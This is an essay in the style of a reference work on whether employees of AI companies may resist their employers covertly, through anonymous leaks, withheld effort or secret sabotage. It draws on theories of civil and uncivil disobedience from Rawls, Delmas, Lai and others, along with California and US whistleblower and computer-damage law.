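# Uncivil disobedience and covert resistance by employees of AI companies

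## What covert resistance at work is, and how it differs from civil disobedience

Covert resistance is principled opposition in which someone deliberately hides the act, its purpose or their own part in it. May an employee who believes that an AI company is doing grave wrong resist it this way, for instance by passing documents to a reporter anonymously or by quietly doing the job badly? Philosophers have debated a related question since the 1960s, whether citizens of a democracy may break the law in protest. On the standard liberal view, some lawbreaking is permissible if people act openly and accept the punishment. More recent writers also defend certain secret, anonymous or evasive acts. Both groups wrote mainly about governments, not employers, so how far their arguments apply to an employee depends on what the employee does and which rules the act breaks.

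In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity, and the company backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June of that year 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking and no law yet prohibited the dangers they feared. Kokotajlo's refusal was open and lawful. A colleague who had the same worries but was less willing to be exposed would have to find another way to act on them.

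### Civil, uncivil and other disobedience

Principled disobedience is deliberate lawbreaking out of moral or political conviction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, the conviction must be sincere but need not be correct or even entirely reasonable. Motive separates principled disobedience from ordinary crime, such as an engineer selling a company's secrets to a rival for money. Sincerity does not require selflessness, so an engineer who leaks out of conviction but also dislikes the boss can still be acting on principle.

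Civil disobedience is the best-known kind of resistance. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice*, the American political philosopher John Rawls defined it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change law or policy. People who engage in it accept the legal consequences, which shows what Rawls called fidelity to law, or respect for the legal system as a whole even while breaking one part of it. He ruled out covert acts because he regarded civil disobedience as a form of public speech. He also limited his theory to nearly just societies and set aside other forms of resistance, some of which he thought "surely justified".

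Uncivil disobedience is principled disobedience that fails at least one of these standards, because it is covert, evasive, violent, destructive or offensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an umbrella term and lists leaks, sabotage, riots, graffiti and the rescue of laboratory animals as examples. These have little in common beyond their incivility, so we can't judge whether an act is right from the label alone and need to assess each type separately.

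Conscientious refusal is closer to everyday working life. Rawls used the term for refusing a direct legal command for reasons of conscience, as when a soldier disobeys an order he thinks is plainly immoral. The authorities normally know about the refusal. When someone hides it, Rawls called it "conscientious evasion", and his example was secretly violating the laws that required the return of escaped slaves. Henry David Thoreau did both. He openly refused to pay a tax and explained why, but he kept quiet about helping people escape slavery. *Conscientious refusal* (2015), an entry in a lexicon of Rawls's terms edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, describes this help as meant to free those people, not to end slavery.

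That contrast also applies in the workplace. A leaker wants the public to learn something, so even an anonymous leak can be an act of communication. An employee who secretly slows a project wants the delay itself. If the plan works, nobody receives a message, and the act looks much more like Thoreau's secret aid than like a protest.

Revolutionaries are further from civil disobedience because they oppose the regime itself. Rawls's "militant" also opposes it, to a lesser degree, and may evade punishment because accepting it would mean recognising a constitution he rejects. An AI employee who hides from an employer need not oppose the political system, and many would be glad if the state stepped in.

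### Five things that "publicity" can mean

Writers mean different things when they say that civil disobedience must be public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five publicity requirements, and an act at work can meet some but not others.

- Openness of the act. An engineer who announces in a team meeting that she will not work on a system acts openly. One who agrees to do the work and then lets it slide does not.
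- A named agent. A protest letter on the company's message board is there for everyone to read, but if nobody has signed it the author remains anonymous.
- Advance warning. A researcher tells management a week ahead that he intends to give an internal safety report to a newspaper.
- Taking responsibility. An employee who leaked a document anonymously comes forward months later, admits it and defends it.
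- Appeal to shared principles. A leaker who argues that the company deceived regulators relies on a principle that almost everyone accepts. A leaker whose only complaint is that scripture forbids the building of thinking machines does not.

Rawls and the philosopher Hugo Bedau, on whose work he drew, held that civil disobedience requires openness, a named agent, advance warning and acceptance of responsibility. Ronald Dworkin and others raised the most obvious objection to the warning requirement, which is that it lets the authorities stop the act before it happens. If the researcher in the example above gave warning, they would probably lose access to the report that afternoon.

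Other theorists have cut the list much further. Kent Greenawalt, Kimberley Brownlee and William Scheuerman hold that a covert, anonymous act can still count as civil if the person later claims it. On this view Edward Snowden was a civil disobedient, because he secretly took and leaked documents about the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, then gave his name and argued his case in public. Candice Delmas, a philosopher who defends some uncivil acts, keeps closer to common usage. She treats acting openly, giving one's name and taking responsibility as standard marks of civility. She calls covert acts uncivil but leaves open whether they are justified.

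The disagreement over Snowden is largely about terminology. It matters even less for an employee who leaks anonymously and never comes forward, because that act is uncivil on both views. Such a leaker can meet only one requirement, the appeal to shared principles, by including an argument with the unsigned document. An employee who secretly does poor work gives no argument unless somebody finds out and asks.

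### Four kinds of act

Four kinds of covert act are open to an employee of an AI company:

1. A protected report: an anonymous report through a channel that the law protects.
2. Unauthorised disclosure: anonymously giving confidential information to the press or an outside group, without permission and outside any protected channel.
3. Withheld effort: staying in post while secretly holding back work or care.
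4. Covert damage: secretly harming the company's models or systems.

Covert interference means secretly slowing, weakening or damaging an employer's work while appearing to do one's job. Withheld effort and covert damage are both forms of it, and they differ roughly as leaving a fault unfixed differs from introducing one.

These acts break different kinds of rules. When someone commits a crime, the state prosecutes on behalf of the public. When someone breaks a contract or another civil duty, the employer decides whether to sue. Breaking a company rule may lead only to a reprimand or dismissal. But many contracts require staff to follow company rules, in which case breaking a rule also breaches the contract.

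A report that the law protects may break no rules. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models, added a section on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. Under that section, which FindLaw reproduces, a developer may not adopt or enforce any rule or contract that stops a covered employee from reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports, and must give the person who made the report monthly updates on what the company has done about it. Federal law also protects some disclosures. Under the provisions that follow the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2018), nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing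 a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

Someone who uses such a channel anonymously is resisting covertly, because they hide their identity. But they are hardly disobeying, since no law forbids the report and the company has no right to forbid it.

The protection is narrow, however. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, finds that any employee may report a violation of law, but only staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic risk where no law has been broken. Nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that phrase. Contractors are not covered. The risk must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Journalists are not on the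 list of people who may receive a report. As of August 2026 there was no federal whistleblower law written for AI, though Sayidali and colleagues describe several proposals before Congress, the strongest of which would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger whether or not it is illegal. Whether a safety researcher's message about a danger is a protected report or an unauthorised disclosure can therefore depend on whether she sends it to the Attorney General or to a newspaper, regardless of whether she acts in secret.

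Unauthorised disclosure will usually break a contract, because the industry's confidentiality agreements have been so broad. It is less clear whether it is also a crime. Trade secret theft is a federal offence in the United States that carries up to ten years in prison, but the leaker must intend the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and must intend or know that the disclosure will injure the owner. Someone who leaks for reasons of conscience may know that publication will hurt the company without intending anyone to profit. Other laws could apply, for example if the leaker broke into files or the material was classified, and the company can sue in any case.

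Withholding effort is also mostly a matter of civil law. The California Labor Code's *§ 2854* (1937) requires paid employees to use "ordinary care and diligence", and its *§ 2865* (1937) makes employees liable to their employer for damage caused by culpable negligence. Neither section creates a crime. In 1972, the English Court of Appeal considered how much effort employees may withhold before breaching their contracts, in a case about railway workers who took industrial action by following their rule book to the letter. Lord Denning held that the rule book was not itself a contract, according to MDWiki's *Secretary of State for Employment v Associated Society of Locomotive Engineers*. He said workers could withdraw their goodwill but had an implied duty not to wilfully obstruct the employer's business. Lord Justice Roskill, another of the judges, doubted that the line was so clear. Work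 done without goodwill, he said in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, "may all too easily cross the borderline" into breach.

English contract law does not bind a Californian employer, but its distinction between withdrawing goodwill and wilfully obstructing the business is useful anywhere. A programmer who stops working weekends does the first, while one who deliberately writes poor code to delay a model does the second. The railwaymen also acted openly, as a union, whereas a programmer who writes poor code in secret deceives the people who rely on the work.

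There is much less legal doubt about covert damage. In August 2025 a US judge sentenced a developer to four years in prison for deploying destructive code on his former employer's network, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. In *Dublin Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Federal Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reported that another man received 18 months for "intentionally causing damage without authorization, to a protected computer". As worded, the offence depends on intent to damage and lack of permission. A good motive might persuade a judge to give a lighter sentence, but the act would still be a crime.

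### Where Delmas's definition stops

Only some of these acts are disobedience in the sense that philosophers usually discuss. Delmas's theory concerns breaches of law. She acknowledges that people also defy social norms and institutional rules, but sets those cases aside. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas 2015) deals only with the unauthorised acquisition and disclosure of classified information about the state, which is illegal by definition. It distinguishes this from corporate whistleblowing, which often stays within the law by using the proper channels. A leak of an AI company's internal documents does not fit her definition, since the secrets belong to a firm, and it may not be a crime either. Covert damage done on principle is plainly uncivil disobedience, but withheld effort probably is not, unless every breach of a civil duty counts as lawbreaking.

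Delmas concedes that real cases don't always fit her categories. Peter Buxtun, an employee of the US Public Health Service, gave the press information about the Tuskegee syphilis experiment after two official protests had failed, and nobody sued him for it. She also notes that people who use only the proper channels may still face retaliation, even though the law is supposed to protect them.

The legal category still affects what an employee has to justify. Liberal philosophers treat disobedience as a special problem because of political obligation, the moral duty to obey the law of a legitimate state. This duty is especially strong where the laws are democratic. An employee who violates only a confidentiality agreement has not directly defied a democratic decision. They have broken a promise to a company and perhaps deceived colleagues, which are ordinary wrongs and sometimes less serious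 ones. Penalties are a poor guide to the seriousness of the four acts, though, because an employee who secretly skimps on safety testing may breach only a duty of diligence and still put far more people at risk than one who commits a crime by deleting a file.

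## The liberal case for acting openly and accepting the consequences

People who lose a vote in a democracy still have to live under the law the winners pass, but they can argue, organise and try again at the next election. Someone who breaks the law instead gives their own judgement more weight than the majority's, and liberal theories of civil disobedience try to explain when that is acceptable. In *The Right to Disobey*, a 1989 review of a book by the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, Feinberg reported wide agreement that breaking a valid law can be morally right even in a largely just democracy. He found much less agreement about which reasons are good enough.

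The worry about disobedience is still serious. Suppose a legislature holds hearings on a new kind of AI model and votes to allow it, and an engineer then wipes the model because she thinks the vote was a mistake. She may be right, but she has taken a veto when everyone else had only one vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the charges philosophers bring against people like her. They say she ignores the duty to obey, encourages anyone with a grievance to do the same, and breaks faith with fellow citizens who put up with the votes they lose. Some critics call this political "blackmail". Rawls accepted that the worry has force, and wrote that, up to a point, it matters more that a society settles what its law is than that it settles it correctly.

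The liberal solution is to break a law but leave the final decision with the majority. A protester who acts openly, explains herself and waits for the police is asking her fellow citizens to reconsider, and they are free to refuse. Rawls described the electorate as the final court of appeal, and civil disobedience as an unusual way of appealing to it. The protester may warn the majority but does not threaten it. An engineer who secretly wipes a model makes no such appeal. If she succeeds, the majority's decision has no effect, and voters may never learn why.

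### The definition and its three conditions

Rawls took the core of his definition of civil disobedience from a 1961 article by Hugo Bedau. The act must be political, meaning that it addresses the majority and rests on the principles of justice behind the constitution. Religious belief or personal morality may support the case for it but cannot be its only basis, and neither can a group's self-interest. The act must also be public because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bedau and Rawls thought that any secrecy would obscure the fact that it was a message, as would violence.

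The protester must also be ready to keep opposing the law if the courts uphold it. Otherwise she is only bringing a test case. But she doesn't have to break the law she objects to. Rawls says people may break traffic or trespass laws to protest something else, such as a foreign policy that ordinary citizens have no way to disobey.

He then set three conditions for justified civil disobedience. He called them presumptions because he expected that they would not hold in some cases.

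The injustice must be serious, clear and long-standing. Rawls had in mind mainly violations of equal basic liberties that everyone can see, such as denying a minority the vote or suppressing a religion. It is much harder to tell whether a tax law is fair, because that depends on economic theory, extensive statistics and what he called "plain hunch". He would therefore leave tax disputes to ordinary politics unless the tax clearly attacked a basic liberty. An employee who fears a disputed danger from AI may be closer to the tax protester than to the citizen who cannot vote.

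Disobedience must also be a last resort, used only after normal appeals made in good faith have failed. Protesters need not have tried every legal method, since appeals can always be repeated, but past attempts must have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic. In extreme cases, they need not appeal first at all. Rawls gives the example of a legislature that bans the religion of a weak and defenceless minority.

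Rawls's final condition is that groups with equally good cases for disobedience should coordinate. He feared that if they all disobeyed at once, respect for the law might break down and the public might lose track of what each group was saying. He suggested an alliance to regulate the total amount of dissent, but admitted that it would be difficult to arrange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there may be no time for this, and that one group's refusal to cooperate should not make another group's protest wrong. The condition is almost impossible to meet for people who resist in secret. If five employees of one company each quietly slow the same project a little, none of them can know how large the combined delay is.

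Even a protester who meets all three conditions has to consider the harm to innocent third parties, and may be unwise to act if the protest is likely to provoke a harsh crackdown. But Rawls listed justified civil disobedience with free elections and independent courts among the things that keep a just constitution stable, because it discourages injustice and helps to correct it. That benefit depends on the public knowing about the protest.

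### What each argument for openness requires

Liberals often conflate several arguments for why disobedience must be open. Some of these arguments require lawbreakers to identify themselves, but others require only that they explain their actions, which they can do anonymously.

Rawls compared civil disobedience to public speech, and speech needs an audience. People must be able to find out that somebody broke the law on purpose, and why. An explanation given afterwards is enough. It can be unsigned, since readers can follow the reasoning in an anonymous pamphlet, and nobody has to be seen going to prison. An anonymous leaker who encloses a letter setting out her reasons has therefore addressed the public, while a programmer who secretly delays a model without telling anyone why has not.

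Fidelity to law is more demanding. The protester rejects one law or policy but lets the courts treat her like anyone else. This requires that the authorities know who she is and that she appear in court. She does not have to warn them beforehand or agree that she deserves punishment. Rawls noted that she accepts the consequences for the sake of the legal system and may contest the charge.

Philosophers disagree about what accepting the consequences requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four possible demands: submitting to arrest and prosecution, pleading guilty, offering no defence, and not complaining about the sentence. Candice Delmas argues that non-evasion, her term for not dodging law enforcement or the courts, requires only the first. Piero Moraro recommends pleading not guilty, so that the protester can deny having wronged the public. On either view, a person can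 show fidelity to law and still go free if the jury acquits her. Such conduct is imperfect evidence of loyalty, though, since people who want to overthrow a government sometimes use civil methods too, because those methods work.

Some people think that fairness also requires punishment. An article about Edward Snowden on the legal website Just Security set out the argument that someone who has benefited from the rule of law is party to an implicit social contract, which includes accepting the penalty for breaking the law. Ten-Herng Lai's *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice* (2021) gives a good reply. On the fairness theory, ordinary criminals benefit from everyone else's obedience without obeying the law themselves, and punishment takes back that unfair advantage. People who make personal sacrifices to remedy a serious injustice by breaking the law have gained no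 advantage for the state to take back.

Openness also lets other people correct mistakes. Rawls considered the objection that his theory invites anarchy because it leaves everyone to decide for themselves when to disobey. He replied that everyone does have to decide, much as scientists decide which theories to accept, but that they must apply publicly recognised principles and remain accountable for what they do. Scientists also publish their reasoning, which lets others find errors in it. Similarly, if a safety researcher concludes from a faulty test that a model is dangerous and announces that she will no longer work on it, a colleague can point out the fault. Her colleagues can't correct her if she secretly corrupts the model, because they don't know what she has done or why.

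Anonymity does less harm here than silence, because critics can rebut an unsigned argument even though they cannot question its author. Punishment is irrelevant here, but timing matters a great deal. Although a later explanation may stop the next person from repeating an error, it cannot undo an irreversible act. This is the best reason for advance warning. The researcher does not have to warn the authorities and could instead talk to anybody who knows the subject and is willing to disagree with her.

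Another argument for accepting punishment starts from a concern that Greenawalt set out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If officials excuse justified lawbreaking, they will sometimes excuse the unjustified kind by mistake. Even when they judge correctly, other people may draw the wrong lesson, and the law will deter them less. The remedy is punishment, or at least a serious risk of it, that people with weaker causes will not accept. This argument requires lawbreakers to give their names only because the state cannot punish someone it cannot identify, and it provides no reason for them to give advance warning.

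But openness can also make imitation more likely, since open protesters often invite others to join them. Greenawalt also pointed out that officials can quietly let a minor breach pass, but may lose respect if they ignore one committed in front of them. A secret act that nobody discovers sets no example. Liberals have a stronger argument against a general rule permitting secret acts. Any employee could rely on such a rule, including one who wanted to disable a model's safety features because he regarded them as censorship, and secrecy would shield him from the consequences if he was wrong.

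### Punishment as proof of sincerity

It is hard to tell a principled lawbreaker from a self-interested one. An employee who leaks an embarrassing document may be alarmed by its contents, resentful about a missed promotion, or both. Rawls thought that even the lawbreaker might not be sure. Complete openness, he wrote, serves "to give bond of one's sincerity", like leaving a deposit. He thought a legal system that accepted sincere belief as a defence might work among very honest people who fully trusted one another, but he expected it to be unstable in actual societies.

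Lai turns this thought into a theory of how civil disobedience works. He borrows the idea of a costly signal from biology, meaning a signal that isn't worth faking. When some gazelles see a cheetah, they jump high in the air instead of running. A slow gazelle would do better to run at once, so the jump is reliable evidence of speed. Political protest has a similar reliability problem. Citizens can support any number of causes by liking posts, answering polls or attending rallies, and people with trivial complaints can do this as easily as people with grave ones. The public has limited attention and isn't good at telling the two apart.

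Civil disobedience helps to distinguish cases that would survive closer scrutiny from those that wouldn't. Someone whose case would collapse has little reason to go to prison for it, because the sacrifice would be wasted. The protest is effective because the protester's sacrifice makes it reliable evidence of a strong case, and on Lai's account that sacrifice comes mainly from state punishment. He thinks prison works better than money for this purpose, because rich and poor people value their freedom about equally and no sponsor can give a protester her lost years back.

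On this reasoning, Daniel Kokotajlo sent a costly signal without breaking any law when he put his OpenAI equity at risk. The signal was not negligible, but it was weaker than prison would have been, because losing the same sum matters less to someone who is already rich, and a wealthy supporter could in principle have made up the loss.

Lai considers several less harsh substitutes for punishment and finds problems with each. Arrest and trial are unpleasant, but they would become routine if everyone knew that the protester would go free at the end. The risk of punishment is a real burden only while courts are likely to convict, and a court that reliably recognised justified disobedience would remove most of that risk. Exile, as in Snowden's case, can be a great hardship, but Lai treats this as an exception because Snowden was avoiding a very long sentence that would itself have been unjust.

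Fines are the most developed alternative. David Lefkowitz, in *In Defense of Penalizing (but not Punishing) Civil Disobedience*, derives a moral right to civil disobedience from the right to take part in politics. He argues that the state may penalise people who exercise this right but may not punish them. Punishment, unlike a penalty, expresses blame. He would set fines high enough to require a real sacrifice but not so high that they deter almost all protest. Lai replies that rich backers could pay the fines or even hire people to disobey, and that a fine starts to look like an entrance fee. A protester might also refuse to pay as a further protest, and the state would then have to decide again whether to punish her.

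Lai argues that the state may not punish justified disobedience, even if punishment would help the protesters' cause, because every plausible theory of punishment requires the person to have done something wrong. He approves of the High Court of Taiwan, which found the leaders of the 2014 Sunflower Movement not guilty because their civil disobedience was justified. But if every court did this, protesters would have much less to lose, and their disobedience would be much less persuasive. A protest that disrupts other people's lives with no prospect of success is hard to justify, so punishing it might become permissible. Punishment would then make the protest effective again, and therefore justified, so punishing it would again be unjust.

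The theory also implies, awkwardly for liberals, that if civil disobedience stops working, the mildest effective act may be an uncivil one that does not depend on punishment. Whether such an act is permissible would depend on how the harm it causes compares with the injustice it prevents. Lai thinks that at least some injustices grave enough to warrant civil disobedience would probably warrant something stronger.

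Lai argues mainly from examples and general reasoning, and he doesn't compare the success of punished and unpunished protests. He concedes that disruption and large numbers also help. Still, arrest seems to make a difference, since officials sometimes refuse to arrest protesters in order to trivialise them, and some British suffragettes had to attack or spit at policemen to get themselves arrested.

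The theory gives an employee a reason to accept punishment only if the success of her act depends on people believing she is sincere. This is true of a leaker who publishes her own judgement that a company is reckless. Her sincerity matters less if she publishes an internal memo that reporters can authenticate, since the memo is equally damning whoever released it. An engineer who secretly delays a project is not trying to convince anybody, so accepting punishment would not prolong the delay, though his sincerity may matter to his own conscience.

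### Acting secretly and answering later

Scheuerman (2021) points out in *Why, Once Again, Civil Disobedience?* that even writers who endorse some version of the standard model of civil disobedience interpret it in sharply different ways. Several liberals have dropped requirements that Rawls and Bedau thought essential.

Ronald Dworkin and the philosopher Brian Smart rejected the requirement to give advance warning because warning lets the authorities prevent the act. Rawls's own comparison of civil disobedience with speech supports them, since protesters should not have to give a warning that prevents them from speaking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-nuclear activists plan to trespass on military property. They could still test their reasoning on a sceptical friend without telling the army.

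Liberals have softened the demand for punishment too. Rawls himself thought courts should take the civil nature of a protest into account and reduce or sometimes suspend the sentence. Dworkin held that the state has a special responsibility to protect civil disobedients where it can do so without great damage to its other policies, which can mean not prosecuting them. Other writers limit the punishment a protester must accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greenawalt noted that punishment can stop dissenters from helping others through later protests, and Scheuerman argues that nobody can reasonably expect people to submit willingly to heavy fines or very long sentences. By that standard, an employee who faces years in prison has a much better excuse for avoiding the courts than one who faces a small fine.

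Greenawalt, Kimberley Brownlee and Scheuerman make the largest concession, which is to allow secrecy if the person later takes responsibility. They too argue from the need to communicate. A leaker who copies files openly will not get them out of the building, so requiring openness from the start would suppress the message that openness is supposed to convey.

In *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, Brownlee replies to an article in which Scheuerman fitted Snowden into Rawls's account of civil disobedience. She rejects that account as too narrow and defines civil disobedience more broadly, as a "constrained, conscientious and communicative breach of law". But she still thinks it matters that people answer for the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a person who tries to keep an objection private and avoid detection gives others reason to doubt that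 the objection is sincere and serious.

A later confession can make up for part of the earlier secrecy. Suppose a researcher secretly gives a company's safety report to a newspaper in March and identifies himself in June. The public then gets his explanation, and he is exposed to dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution, so he has also risked something in order to be believed. He shows fidelity to law in the strict sense only if he stays to face the courts. But unless he quietly asked for advice before the leak, he gave nobody the chance to talk him out of it, and confessing later can't change that.

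The length of the delay matters too. If the employee comes forward only after the company has gone bankrupt and the time limit for prosecution has passed, he takes responsibility in name only, because nothing can happen to him. Until he comes forward, other people can't tell whether he is a civil disobedient who plans to identify himself later or someone who plans to stay hidden for good.

### What the relaxed view still excludes

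Even the most permissive of these liberals would not call an act civil if the person responsible never answers for it. That does not make the act wrong, but anyone who defends it needs a justification that does not rely on that person's willingness to face the public.

If an anonymous leaker encloses her reasons, the public has her explanation and critics can attack her argument, so excluding her act from civil disobedience can look pedantic. But if she never comes forward, nobody can ask her which documents she left out or hold her responsible if publication injured a bystander. Her readers have to trust her selection without knowing anything about her.

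Covert interference is much further than leaking from anything that liberals have defended as civil disobedience. A leaker can come forward once the documents are out without undoing the disclosure. An employee who secretly holds back effort can explain himself only after he has finished, because the company would replace him the same day if he spoke up sooner. If he never does, his colleagues will blame the delay on bad luck or a hard problem, and neither they nor the public will have reason to ask whether he was right.

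## Delmas's case for uncivil disobedience

Liberal theorists start from a presumption against breaking the law and rely on civility to overcome it. In *A Duty to Resist*, Delmas (2018) starts instead from the reasons for thinking that people should obey the law. She argues that under serious injustice, those same reasons give people a duty to resist, and that the right way to resist is sometimes secret, evasive or otherwise uncivil.

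Most liberals defend even civil disobedience only as something people may do. If Delmas is right, an employee who learns of a grave wrong and does nothing may be failing in a duty.

### From obeying the law to resisting injustice

Philosophers who believe in political obligation disagree about where it comes from. Delmas argues that each of the four leading explanations can also count against obedience.

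- The duty of justice. People should support just institutions and help to improve them. They normally do this by obeying the law, but if officials are hiding serious abuses, exposing them may do more for just institutions than keeping quiet.
- Fairness. People who benefit from a cooperative arrangement should do their share to keep it going. If the arrangement exploits some of its members, though, the others do wrong by continuing to comply and collect the benefits. Delmas compares this to free riding.
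- The Samaritan duty. People should rescue others from serious danger when they can do so at a reasonable cost. A working legal system protects everyone from the dangers of lawlessness, and obedience is each person's contribution to that protection. But the law sometimes forbids a rescue.
- Political association. Members of a political community have obligations to one another simply because they belong to it. When its laws or customs treat some members as inferiors, those obligations can require the rest to take their side.

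The reasoning is the same each time. Obedience matters because it serves some more basic duty, such as treating others fairly. Under injustice, obeying can do nothing for that duty or even violate it. Anyone who accepts the duty must then fulfil it another way, which may be illegal. Whether the illegal act should also be public depends on what would work, since a duty to rescue people or treat them fairly requires neither publicity nor secrecy.

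Delmas's duty to resist is an imperfect duty, which means that people can choose when and how to act on it. Other considerations can outweigh it, and it doesn't require heroic sacrifice. It does rule out doing nothing, because she thinks inaction can help sustain an unjust status quo. Much of what she recommends is legal, including boycotts, donations and listening to victims. Her theory alone doesn't imply that a particular person must commit a particular secret act. That depends on the injustice, the person's relation to it and what else they could do.

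Delmas also declines to say whether countries like the United States are legitimate. This question matters a great deal to most liberals, because they think people may disobey a legitimate state only civilly, whereas revolution may be justified against an illegitimate one. She thinks the duty to resist exists in both, so someone can use her argument without believing that their democracy is illegitimate.

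### A rescue that the law forbids

Of the four duties, the Samaritan duty is the easiest to trace to an uncivil act. The philosopher Christopher Wellman uses it to justify the state. He argues that the state may coerce each citizen because coercion is how it rescues them all from life without law, and that citizens should obey because each has a duty to do their share of the rescue.

Now suppose a farmer on the French side of the border with Italy finds a man without papers on a mountain road one winter night, soaked and dangerously cold. The law forbids the farmer to shelter him or drive him anywhere. The man may die, and the farmer can save him by giving him a blanket and a bed and accepting some legal risk, so he has a Samaritan duty to help. His duty to obey the law counts against helping. But on Wellman's theory that is also a duty to rescue people, and it is hard to see how it could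 forbid this rescue, since the man could die without it and one farmer's disobedience will not make France lawless.

He should therefore break the law, probably in secret, because if he warns the police they may take the man away. Delmas mentions a real French farmer, Cédric Herrou, who was accused of helping migrants cross this border and said he thought it was his duty. In her chapter of Schwartzberg's *Protest and Dissent* (2020), she makes the same point about the Sanctuary movement, whose members shelter undocumented migrants and move them to safer places. If they worked openly, they would fail and endanger the people they were trying to help.

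The argument depends heavily on cost. *The Costs of Disobedience*, a reply to Delmas, states the Samaritan principle as a duty to rescue others when we can do so without unreasonable cost to ourselves or anyone else. If the farmer faced ten years in prison for hiding the man, he might no longer have a duty to help, but he would still be free to do so, and people would admire him for it. But if hiding the man endangered a neighbour's family, it would be doubtful whether the farmer was permitted to help at all.

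Delmas extends the argument from single rescues to "persistent Samaritan perils", where unjust laws or practices keep exposing people to danger. She argues that people in these cases have a duty to use civil disobedience to get the laws or practices changed. She has had to answer the objection that this stretches the Samaritan duty too far, and the objection has some force. The farmer can see the man, knows what he needs and will know by morning whether the help worked. Someone trying to avert a danger that is years away, or spread thinly across a population, knows none of this. They may still have a duty to help, but the duty gives them much less guidance about which acts would count as a rescue.

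### How tight the link is

Sevel (2022), in a review of *A Duty to Resist*, complains that Delmas never makes clear how the reasons for obeying produce a duty to resist. He quotes her making three different claims, that the new duties rely "on the same grounds" as the duty to obey, that they are a "friendly extension" of it, and that they "derive from" liberal norms. On the strongest reading, anyone who accepts a traditional argument for obeying the law must also accept uncivil resistance. Rawls's duty to support just institutions would then sometimes require people to riot or even to commit acts of terrorism, which Sevel says a note in the book allows for. On the weakest reading, a liberal can accept a duty to resist without contradicting herself, but the argument gives her no reason to accept it.

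A reading between these two is defensible. On this reading, the Samaritan duty entails a duty to break the law only together with the facts about the man on the road. Each case then needs its own factual premises, and someone who believes in a duty to obey the law can accept the principle but dispute the facts. They can also dispute how the two duties should be weighed. Delmas concedes that a duty to resist may conflict with the duty to obey, and that she and defenders of the duty to obey might disagree about which should take priority.

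In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, Lai gives a tidier version of the argument, claiming only that uncivil acts are sometimes justified, not that anyone has a duty to commit them. Many liberals say that the considerations behind the duty to obey the law can also justify civil disobedience. Lai replies that responding properly to those considerations sometimes requires an uncivil act. Liberals must then either accept some uncivil disobedience or reject civil disobedience altogether, which is implausible. They could still answer that openness and acceptance of punishment have a special moral status, but Lai considers and rejects this objection. His argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants an absolute ban on uncivil disobedience, but it doesn't establish which uncivil acts are justified.

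Sevel also criticises how Delmas identifies injustice. Delmas borrows the economist Amartya Sen's idea that it is easier to recognise injustice than to define justice. Sevel regards this as a crude appeal to intuition, and objects that Delmas judges one case after another without studying the facts. The objection matters little where the injustice is as plain as racial segregation, but it is much more serious where informed people disagree about whether an injustice exists, because a confident resister may be mistaken.

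### A category defined by what it lacks

Delmas (2026) is more cautious in *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience*. She defines uncivil disobedience as disobedience that is not civil, and she adds respectful behaviour to the usual marks of civility.

Delmas adopts the narrow liberal definition for pragmatic reasons, not because she thinks it is the best one. Most people in countries like the United States understand civil disobedience this way, so a writer who calls sabotage "civil" convinces few of them and ends up arguing about a word. Conceding the word lets the writer move more quickly to whether the act was right. Usage varies by country. Many people in France regard the 1999 dismantling by farmers of a McDonald's under construction in Millau as a model of civil disobedience. Delmas also accepts the philosopher José Medina's point that civility comes in degrees and depends partly on who is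 protesting, though she thinks secrecy is easier to establish than disrespect.

Scheuerman objects that uncivil disobedience is only a "residual category", a name for everything that a narrow definition of civil disobedience leaves out. It groups offensive but peaceful protest with sabotage, armed resistance and whistleblowing. In his view, this hides the differences that determine when each is acceptable.

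Delmas replies that the label is not meant to settle whether an act is right. She denies that uncivil disobedience can be given a blanket defence, and proposes two stages instead. The first is to develop an ethics for each type of act, such as leaking or environmental sabotage, with its own defining features and conditions. The second is to judge the particular case by asking whether the injustice was real and whether the tactics suited it. She argues that a loose category forces people to look closely at each act. A broad definition of civil disobedience is also loose, since it groups leaks and vandalism with sit-ins.

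This reply concedes most of what Scheuerman wanted. If every type needs a separate defence, the category explains very little, and a good argument for leaking does not help justify sabotage. But the category is still useful because Delmas can ask whether an act was justified without first showing that the lawbreaker respected the law or felt some bond with fellow citizens. Writers who stretch the word "civil" usually have to show one or the other.

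*The Ethics of Uncivil Protest and Resistance*, a collection edited by Delmas and Pasternak (2026), challenges the view that civil disobedience is the only permissible form of illegal protest in a democracy, according to the Collegium de Lyon (2026). In its first chapter, Temi Ogunye maps "conscientious, communicative rule-breaking". Rule-breaking is broader than lawbreaking and could include a breach of company policy. But a slowdown that the employee hopes nobody will notice doesn't fit this description either, because it communicates nothing.

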